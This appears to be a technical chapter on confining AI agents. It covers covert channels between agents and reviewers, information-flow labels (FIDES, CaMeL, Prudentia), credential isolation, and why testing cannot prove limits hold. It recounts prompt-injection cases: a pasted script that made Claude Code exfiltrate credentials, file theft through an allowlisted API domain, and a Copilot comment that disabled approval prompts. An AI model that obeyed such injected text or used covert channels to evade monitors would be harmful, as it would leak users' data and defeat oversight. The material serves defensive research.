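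A covert channel passes information through a resource not meant for communication. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for an early time-sharing system, describes the classic case, in which one process fills a shared resource so that another can tell it is full. Agents that share a machine or service can signal each other in many similar ways.

| Shared resource | How one agent sends a 1 | How another agent reads it |
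|---|---|---|
| File | Creates an empty file with an agreed name | Checks whether the file exists |
| Cache | Requests a page, so the system keeps a copy | Requests the same page and measures whether it arrives faster |
| Queue | Submits many jobs | Notices that its own job takes longer |
| Budget | Spends a few cents | Checks whether the balance has fallen |

Operators add shared budgets for safety, but agents can also use them to communicate. Giving each agent its own budget closes this channel, but Khan found that this can leave each agent with too little for a single call.

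### How much one bit a second carries

Even a channel that carries only one bit a second can carry 86,400 bits in a day. That is 10.8 kilobytes, enough for roughly 1,800 words of English. The same channel can carry a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of criteria for secure computers, sets thresholds for these rates.

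| Rate | Data per day | Time to send a 256-bit key | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 1.08 kilobytes | 43 minutes | Provide auditing above this rate where possible |
| 1 bit per second | 10.8 kilobytes | 4 minutes 16 seconds | Acceptable in most settings below this rate |
| 100 bits per second | 1.08 megabytes | 2.6 seconds | High above this rate |

The guideline uses 100 bits per second because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. These thresholds make some sense for protecting a large archive, but they give little protection to a password or a key. Replacing keys every few minutes would help more than slowing the channel slightly.

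### Why designers slow these channels down

To remove every covert channel, a designer would first have to find them all. Lampson doubts that any rigorous method could do this even for a moderately complex system. The designer would then have to make each shared resource behave the same way whatever the other agents do, which loses much of the benefit of sharing it. For example, a cache that delays every response to match the slowest one leaks nothing through its timing, but it no longer saves any time.

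In a 1975 reply to Lampson, summarized in lecture notes from Purdue University, the computer scientist Steven Lipner thought that designers could close storage channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance too much. One idea was to give each program a clock that depends only on its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users can also tell the time from outside the system.

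Random noise slows a channel without closing it. Suppose an agent sends one signal a second, and noise flips each one with probability *p* = 0.45, so the receiver does only slightly better than guessing. The capacity of this channel is 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), or about 0.007 bits per signal. With an ideal code, a 256-bit key would still get through in about ten hours. Lampson points out that a suitable code works however small the sender's effect on what the receiver observes, provided it is not zero.

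Lampson's stricter solution is masking, in which the caller decides everything that the program sends into permitted and covert channels. The system may have to slow the program down or generate meaningless disk activity to hide what the program is doing. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. For agents, an operator could release replies only at fixed times and restrict their form. A reviewing agent that can answer only "approve", "reject" or "unsure" conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per answer, whereas a 500-word report can convey thousands of bits.

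### What isolation costs

Lampson also considered total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program, and called it "quite impractical". Isolating agents this way would mean giving each one its own machine, software packages, caches and budget. Noninterference is the strict goal that nothing one agent does can affect what another observes.

Giving agents separate resources uses more memory and repeats downloads, but the harm to their work is often a bigger drawback. Three isolated coding agents can each change their own copy of a program, but they may solve the same problem twice or make incompatible changes that nobody notices until someone combines the copies. If one agent finds that a test is broken, the others have to find out for themselves. The agents need a channel to share such discoveries, and a channel that carries useful text can also carry a key or a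 malicious instruction.

So the operator has to decide which agents need to be kept apart. If two agents already exchange free-text reports, removing a slow timing channel between them gains almost nothing. Removing such a channel is easier to justify between agents that work for rival clients, or between an agent and the reviewer that checks its work.

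## How can access to data be limited by construction?

An agent cannot leak a password it has never been able to read, however many channels it shares with other agents. The strongest way to protect a secret is therefore to keep it out of the sandbox. This works whether the danger comes from an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude Code had access to an employee's cloud credentials and sent them out in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher had emailed the employee a prompt ready to paste. Most of it read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep a user's credentials, encode the contents and send them out.

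Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The theft would have failed if a file boundary had hidden the credentials or an egress control (a limit on what a system can send over the network) had blocked the outside address.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent can send out any file it can read. Without a file limit, it can change files that help it escape the sandbox and regain network access.

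Agents can often use a credential without holding it. Claude Code on the web runs in a cloud sandbox and saves its work to the user's repository on GitHub, a service for storing code. The real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and the agent inside has only a substitute that works with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks the substitute and confirms that the upload is going to the permitted branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request. A hijacked agent could still upload bad code to that branch, but it could not steal the real token and use it elsewhere.

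Keeping data out of an agent's environment isn't an option when the agent has to read that data. After the exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the working prompt on Slack, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Hiding Slack from those agents would have made them useless for their work.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information flow control lets an agent read sensitive or suspicious data but restricts what the agent can do afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) attaches two labels to each piece of data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. The integrity label marks it as untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered it, and as trusted otherwise.

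If an agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, *z* gets the label ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), where ⊔ (the "join") combines two labels into one at least as strict as both. Only people allowed to read both sources may read the result, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the answer gets the combined label of all the text in the model's context.

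Suppose Ana asks her agent to compare her company's confidential price list with a competitor's web page and email a summary to a supplier. The web page contains a hidden instruction for the agent to include the whole price list in the email.

| Step | Who may read the context | Integrity of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Everyone | Trusted |
| The agent reads the price list | Ana and Ben | Trusted |
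| The agent reads the web page | Ana and Ben | Untrusted |
| The agent tries to email the supplier | Ana and Ben | Untrusted |

Before the email is sent, a policy engine outside the model checks two conditions: whether the agent was in a trusted context when it decided to send the email, and whether every recipient is allowed to read the data. A common policy requires at least one of these. The email to the supplier meets neither, so the engine blocks it. An email to Ben would pass, because he is allowed to read the price list. The engine doesn't check whether the web page deceived the agent, so it would block the same email even if the page were harmless.

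If the agent had read only the price list, it could have emailed the list to the supplier. The policy allows this because Ana may share the list, and a decision made in a trusted context is assumed to reflect what she wants. This approach, called robust declassification, lets the user release data but stops injected text from doing so. It would not have stopped the theft in Anthropic's exercise, because anything the user pastes counts as trusted. Requiring both conditions would have stopped the theft, provided that someone had labelled the credentials file as confidential.

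Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which prevents secret data from flowing directly into places outsiders can see. An outsider might still learn something from which tools the agent calls, or through a covert channel. Preventing leaks through the choice of tools would more or less mean forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent reads anything secret.

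### CaMeL writes the plan first

In Ana's case, reading one web page restricts everything the agent does afterwards. Designers can avoid much of this restriction by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, takes this idea furthest. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after more than two years of "alarmingly little progress".

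*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the client whose address is in the meeting notes.

1. A privileged model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that opens the notes, finds the address and sends the report.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its origin and with who may have access to it.
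3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address in a fixed format.
4. Before the email leaves, the interpreter checks the labels on the address and the report against the email tool's policy.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's calendar, it has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the notes has no tools. But an attacker who can edit the notes could replace the client's address with their own, and the program would then carry out its original plan with the wrong recipient. The policy in the fourth step can prevent this by refusing an address that came from an untrusted source.

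CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its capabilities are labels on data, unlike the unforgeable references that Miller and Shapiro describe.

The privileged model has to plan, and write code to process tool output, without seeing any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that developers therefore had to document the exact format of every tool's output beforehand. This is a one-time job for a fixed set of tools. Planning for an agent that operates a computer through its screen is much harder. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the main version's plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark.

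CaMeL can plan for several outcomes the model predicts, but it can't add steps because of something it reads. It therefore mostly can't handle a request to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, because the steps are given only in the list.

### FIDES decides as it goes

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets its planner model choose each step after seeing the results of the previous one. If a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract information from it. The planner can also read the variable itself, but the context then takes on the stricter label.

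Suppose a user asks the agent to check their email for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a second variable and passes that to the calendar tool. The emails influence the plan by a single bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. An operator can write a policy that accepts a yes or no, but not free text, from an untrusted source.

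This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, but some of its safety then depends on the checks. A planner that opens a malicious email can be hijacked, and only the policy engine stops it from acting on the email's instructions.

### What the benchmarks found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and hid the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policy checks were switched off, and none succeeded when they were on.

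The result of zero successful attacks is limited evidence of security in real use. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Real operators don't know in advance where attackers will hide their instructions. A simple agent with the same labels and checks also let through no attacks, so the result mostly confirms that the checks work when the labels are right.

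The cost in completed tasks was high. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | No defence | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

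Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner that also has policy checks. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an undefended agent. Many of the failures are intended. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

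Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks as of mid-2025. That figure comes from a separate evaluation, so it does not show that CaMeL loses fewer tasks than FIDES. Both systems are designed to guarantee that a tool call runs only if it satisfies the policy, as long as the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair. Researchers test the defended agent without human help, but in practice an undefended agent would need a person to approve every consequential action. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planner about the labels and policies so it can avoid plans the engine would refuse. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without any human approval.

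| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Simple agent that needs approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Simple agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

If people can approve actions that the policy refuses, the gap in completed tasks mostly disappears. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals. These experiments assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. That is optimistic, given how many prompts Claude Code's users approved.

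On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, attackers diverted the undefended agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the only ordinary tasks in WASP are posting a comment and upvoting a post. The agent can do both without reading any untrusted text, so the benchmark doesn't test the harder tasks that require reading it.

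Products have started to include these defences, but not yet as built-in limits. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. Users have to turn this support on with a feature flag, and it does not yet cover all tools. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, the developer turns enforcement on with a line of configuration. The checks do not depend on the model's judgement, but anyone who controls these settings can leave the checks off.

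### The approved domain

Claude Cowork's virtual machine could send traffic only to internet domains on an allowlist. The list included the domain of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it. An outside researcher found that this access was enough to steal files.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them through Anthropic's file service. The egress proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly", yet the files ended up in the attacker's account.

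Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. It now describes each entry as granting access to every function the agent can reach at that domain. Approving the API domain so that Claude could answer questions had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The same problem arises with any large service that lets strangers open accounts, such as a code host or cloud storage provider.

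Labels would have had the same weakness if the policy identified recipients by domain, because the domain was the same for the user and the attacker. To refuse the upload, the policy engine would have to identify the account receiving the files.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that ties each request to the session. The proxy intercepts traffic to the API and passes on only requests that carry the token issued to that machine, so it rejects the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make the server fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

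The proxy runs in the same machine as the code it restricts, so if that code gained full control of the machine, it might be able to bypass the proxy. A check outside the machine would be harder to reach, but it would need a reliable way to identify the source of each request.

Anthropic also reports that the widely used isolation software in its products held, while the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. This is a reason to keep custom checks small, in line with Anderson's size requirement, and to use established components for the rest.

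### When labels spread too far

Labels on an agent's context only become stricter. In Microsoft's example, an agent answers Alex's emails. One email, from Priya, contains sales figures that only she and Alex may read. Another is from Marco, and only he and Alex may read it. After the agent has read both, only Alex may read everything in its context, since {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex first. This prevents it from leaking the sales figures, but it also blocks a reply that says only "thanks".

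This is called label creep, and it gets worse as agents work for longer and share results. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to vary the number and kinds of agents and how they were connected. Some arrangements lost less work than others, but none of the design choices fully prevented the loss. A simulator can't show how large the problem would be in a real company, but the basic result is plausible because labels that only get stricter will eventually restrict any agent that keeps reading new material.

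One way to slow label creep is to identify which messages influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from those alone. Costa and colleagues mention this method but do not use it in FIDES. In Alex's case, the agent would rewrite its reply to Marco without Priya's email in its context, so the reply would no longer inherit the email's label.

### Who may lower a label

Eventually, someone has to decide that a piece of data is safer than its label indicates. The agent can't make that decision, because an attacker could then instruct it to lower the label.

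In Prudentia, the agent can ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. Suppose an email lists ten tasks. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves time, but if the email also contains a malicious eleventh task that the user overlooks, the endorsement covers that too. Kolluri and colleagues do not let users lower confidentiality labels in this way. The user has to approve each disclosure separately, because whether it is appropriate to share something depends heavily on the situation.

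Zhang's Agent libOS ties each release to one agent, one recipient, the exact content and the versions of its sources. A release works only once, and the agent needs a new release if it changes a word of the message or the address it goes to. This gives an attacker very little to exploit, but it interrupts the user more often.

An operator could instead have software lower labels automatically, for example after a classifier finds no sign of prompt injection. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such classifiers can dilute the guarantee. *APPA* (2026) limits the damage with a ceiling, declared in advance, on how trusted a classifier can label data. The classifier can still mislabel data within that limit, so the choice of ceiling matters more than the classifier's usual accuracy.

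The people who assign the original labels have just as much influence. In Microsoft's integration with GitHub, everything in a private repository counts as trusted. But private repositories often contain code and documents copied from the internet, and an instruction hidden in that material would start out labeled as trusted.

### Harm through permitted flows

Even with correct labels, an attacker can do damage without breaking any rule. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues cut that number to zero after inspecting the cases by hand. Across the systems they tested, they excluded attacks whose tool call the policy had blocked, Slack messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. Their zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but it doesn't rule out harm.

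Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The model may follow it, in which case the agent still uses the right tool to message the right person, but the colleague learns nothing about the emails. The operator could require the message's content to be trusted, as well as the decision to send it, but then the agent could never send a summary of anything an outsider wrote.

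A person who reads the agent's output can also be tricked into doing the damage. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The agent has no permission to forward it, but it may repeat the instruction in its summary, and an employee who thinks the instruction is genuine may send the file. They suggest scanning the agent's answers for such instructions, which would bring back the fallible detection that labels are meant to replace.

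Labels don't prevent ordinary mistakes either. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because outsiders could have written them, and the planner never opened them. It saw one large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the planner hadn't read the untrusted descriptions, so its context was still labelled trusted.

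## Why is it hard to test that something cannot happen?

No attack in the AgentDojo benchmark broke FIDES's policy while its checks were on. The result would be the same whether the checks make a violation impossible or the benchmark just doesn't include an attack that works.

### What a single run can settle

A safety property is a rule that some bad event never happens, such as "the agent never sends anything over the network after reading a file". *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) requires that an observer can detect the bad event within a finite time and that nothing that happens later can make up for it. An agent that reads a file and then sends a message has broken the rule, however well it behaves afterwards.

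No finite number of good runs can prove a safety property, because the next run may go wrong, and one bad run is enough to disprove it. Even a small part of what an agent can do is too large to test completely. There are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible 20-character shell commands using the 95 printable characters on an ordinary keyboard, and testing a billion of them every second would take roughly 10²³ years. A good run may also not test the limit at all. In Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, Claude Code's model never tried to reach the internal machine.

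Other rules require that something eventually happens, for example that every held action gets a decision. These are liveness properties, and no finite run can refute one, because the decision may still come. Adding a time limit, such as five minutes, turns the rule into a safety property.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before a violation. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done with other inputs. It can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

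- The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation can repair it.
- Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so this kind of monitor can exactly enforce only safety properties. Schneider describes each rule as a small machine that changes state as the program acts. The machine for the rule against sending after reading has two states.

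| State | Agent reads a file | Agent sends a message | Agent does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change state | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the agent | Allow |

The monitor has to store only one fact, but it still has to meet Anderson's requirements. Complete mediation can be hard to achieve because, as Schneider warns, some ways of sending a message may be hidden deep inside the program.

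A monitor can't enforce some safety properties. It can't ensure that "no user waits more than ten seconds", because it can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts ten program steps instead, the monitor can stop the program before the eleventh. Similarly, a gate can refuse all of an agent's side effects after 5 p.m., but it can't make the agent finish its report by then. It could also block all other actions between cancelling a customer's old contract and setting up the new one, but it can't force the agent to set up the new one.

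Monitors combine well. If one enforces a spending cap and another a list of permitted folders, using both enforces both rules, because blocking more of an agent's possible runs never breaks a safety property.

### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file and later tells an outside recruiter that an interview is on Tuesday. The log contains a permitted read and a message that looks harmless, but the agent might have chosen the day to reveal whether the director earns more than $200,000.

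| | Director earns more than $200,000 | Director earns less |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | "Tuesday" | "Tuesday" |
| Leaking agent | "Tuesday" | "Thursday" |

In the first case, the two agents produce identical logs. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what the agent would have written if the salary had been different.

The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the relevant rule, noninterference, in 1982. They divided users into those with high and low clearance and required that removing every command from the high users leaves the low users' observations unchanged. As Clarkson and Schneider formulate it, a system with the set of possible runs *T* must satisfy:

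∀ *t* ∈ *T*, ∃ *t′* ∈ *T*: high(*t′*) is empty and low(*t′*) = low(*t*)

Here high(*t*) is the sequence of inputs from high users in run *t*, and low(*t*) is everything that low users enter or see. So for every run, there must be a run with no input from high users that looks the same to low users. Whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible, so no single log can show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a system's whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

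A few runs are still enough to refute some hyperproperties. One example is the rule that the same public inputs must always lead to the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are. A tester can run two copies of the system with the same public inputs and different secrets, and one mismatch in the public outputs refutes the rule. The rule is then an ordinary safety property of the two copies together, which testers and proof tools can already handle.

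Language models make this harder because they choose words partly at random, so two outputs can differ without any leak. The tester has to fix the randomness or compare how often each output occurs. In the noisy channel described earlier, where noise flips 45% of the signals, a standard statistical test would need roughly 390 runs with each value of the secret to have an 80% chance of detecting the leak. The tester also has to measure the right output, because comparing messages will not reveal a leak through response time or another covert channel.

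For some other rules, no finite set of runs can show that a system breaks them. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs. However slow the observed runs were, enough fast ones could still bring the average under the limit. An average budget, such as one dollar per task across all tasks, has the same problem.

Adding restrictions to a system can even make it break some rules about information. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and nothing determines which of the three it will be. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If someone restricts the system to outputting the secret bit, it reveals the secret every time. An operator who adds a limit to an agent may therefore have to repeat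 the tests for leaks, even though the new limit only removes behaviour.

### Which limits a log can check

The same kind of limit can often take either form, depending on how strictly the operator states it.

| Limit on | Rule that one run can break | Rule that requires comparing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent never deletes files outside the project | Outsiders cannot make the agent do anything it would not otherwise do |
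| Budgets | The agents together never spend more than $100 | The average cost of all tasks stays below $1 |
| Coordination | The researcher never sends the writer a message | Nothing the researcher does changes what the writer observes |
| Data | The agent never opens the credentials file | The agent's replies reveal nothing about the credentials |

Operators can usually state limits on actions and budgets so that a violation can be found in a single run, meaning the combined record of all the agents. For data and coordination, they often care about limits whose violations can be found only by comparing runs.

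Detecting coordination can require comparing more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider consider a secret split into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If a system reveals a different share in each run, any *k* − 1 logs look harmless. An investigator would face the same problem if several agents each released one piece of a document in separate sessions.

In practice, designers replace the rule they want with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow do this. FIDES's label checks, for example, depend on what the agent has read rather than on what its email reveals. The stricter rule is much easier to test, but it blocks some harmless actions, and label creep is one result.

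### Comparing an agent with a reference agent

The traditional rule against tampering is that untrusted input must not influence trusted output. A useful agent breaks this rule by design, for example when it pays the amount stated on an invoice. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model reads untrusted content only as data and never follows instructions in it. The paper applies the same method to programs split between an enclave (a protected area of a processor) and the untrusted software outside it. In that case, the reference is a version of the program that runs entirely inside the enclave.

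An agent has relative integrity if the reference could also produce every sequence of trusted inputs and effects that an attacker can cause. The reference must receive the same trusted inputs but may read different untrusted content. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent obeys an instruction hidden in the invoice.

| Hidden instruction | Could the reference agent do the same? | Relative integrity |
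|---|---|---|
| Change the payee to Mallory | Yes, if the invoice named Mallory as the payee | Holds |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | No, because the plan makes only one payment | Fails |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | No, because the plan deletes nothing | Fails |

Accepting the changed payee makes sense because an attacker who can write the invoice could put Mallory's name in the payee field without using a hidden instruction. The weakness is in the plan, and a list of approved payees would fix it.

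To prove a violation from a log with two payments, the tester must also show that no invoice could make the reference pay twice. This is easy here because the plan contains one payment command and never returns to it. The tester also needs another run with the same trusted inputs and a different outcome. Otherwise, the double payment could be a bug in the plan that happens whatever the invoice contains.

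Dongol applies a similar comparison to leaks and adds a stronger property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. This matters for a support desk agent that uses its model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential. An attacker might write only that the check has already succeeded. If the model accepts this, the log looks like an ordinary login, and an honest customer with the right credential would get the same reply. But the attacker's email works for every customer, which no single email to the reference agent can do.

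In recorded rounds of Tensor Trust, a game in which players guard accounts with prompts, one 18-character phrase opened 43 accounts, which had 36 different access codes between them. Dongol selected these accounts because the phrase worked on them, so they do not show how common the flaw is. Having ordinary software check the access code, instead of the model, fixes the flaw.

The comparison also shows how much the timing of a defence matters. If, before the agent reads anything untrusted, a defence withdraws every tool that an injection could misuse, it satisfies all of Dongol's properties but also blocks legitimate uses of those tools. Withdrawing them after the first untrusted read can fail every property. A flaw reported in GitHub Copilot in 2025 let a comment in a source file make the agent turn off its approval prompts by editing a settings file, and then run a command that the reference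 agent would never have run. Dongol's fixes include keeping the settings out of the agent's reach.

These verdicts apply to simplified models of agents whose plan is fixed before they read untrusted content, so they do not cover agents such as FIDES that choose each step as they go. They also leave out timing and other side channels.

### How little a clean record shows

Testers can still estimate how often a limit fails. If each independent test fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

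*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n* because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 36 | 8% |
| 280 | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Even if all 280 of the harmful calls in Fokou's tests of OpenParallax had been blocked, the true failure rate could still have been 1.1%. At that rate, 100 further attempts would have about a 66% chance of getting through at least once. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten failures if 10,000 agents each made 100 attempts. Supporting a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests if there are no failures, and about 474,000 if there is one.

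The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble later use. Hossain and Mahmud's 36 clean results with their containment floor came from six wordings, so they are weaker evidence than clean results from 36 different requests would be. Clean tests of a coding agent in its default mode don't support any bound for bypass mode.

Engineers met the same problem in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a required software failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours of operation. At that rate, testers would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

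Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, repairs reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. At ten inputs a second, meeting the flight requirement would take a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

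Combining two defences helps less than it appears to. If each of two network barriers fails once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Barriers built on the same kernel might share a flaw. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. Confirming the combined rate directly would take about three million tests without a joint failure.

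The exception is a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system to the flight standard would take 16 days if it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. A small gate outside the model can come closer to these conditions than a whole agent can, because testers can send it requests without waiting for a model. SoundGate matched its formal model on 12 million random operations. If those count as independent tests, the two disagree on fewer than about one in four million operations chosen in the same random way.

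### When an attacker chooses the tests

Software does not wear out. As Butler and Finelli point out, its faults are there from the start, and its failure rate depends on the inputs it receives; an attacker can choose those inputs.

Suppose a check fails on one file name in ten million. A tester who tries 300,000 random names has about a 3% chance of finding the flaw, and would probably report that the check fails on at most 1 in 100,000 names. That bound is correct for random names, but an attacker who reads the code and works out which name is mishandled can get past the check every time.

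In adaptive testing, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make models produce harmful content. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

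The newest comparison, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that use websites. Against one defence, fixed attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time and adaptive attacks 80.6%. Across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but most of the defences were already weak against fixed attacks, so adaptation explains only part of that figure. The attacks also worked on two models they had not been adapted to, with average success rates from 84% to 95%. An attacker could therefore search for a weakness on a private copy without triggering the target's alarms.

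These results mainly concern prompts, training and detectors, which depend on a model's judgement. They don't show that a kernel rule or a missing network device would fail in the same way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this distinction, but warns that a test with fixed attacks "is not a robustness certificate". Checking only whether an operation is permitted, as a gate can, is much simpler than detecting malicious intent.

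Adaptive tests have produced far less evidence about limits enforced outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the reported results for most such defences cover only fixed benchmarks, and that researchers have no standard, independent way to test them adaptively. *guardscope* (2026) counts one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces a policy. The monitor withstood the attacks, but the test used a single attack template.

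*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no adaptive attack succeeded against an agent constrained by a policy. When a language model selected the policy, however, attackers breached about 10% of the banking scenarios, though none in the other three settings. Enforcement can work perfectly and still apply the wrong policy, so a tester has to attack the choice of policy as well as its enforcement.

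A failed search does not produce a bound like 3/*n*, because the attempts are not random and a more skilled attacker may look somewhere else. The failure is stronger evidence when the attacker knew the design, had a large budget and could try every route around the check. Covering the inputs that nobody tried requires reasoning about the code itself, which is the purpose of formal proof.

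## How are built-in limits tested when they have no off switch?

Engineers normally find out what a safeguard does by running the same system with and without it. They can't do this with a built-in limit because it can't be removed. If the developer adds a test mode that lifts the limit, anyone who can turn on that mode can switch off the limit, so it is no longer built in. OpenAI and Anthropic could run their cyber evaluations without classifiers only because the classifiers were optional.

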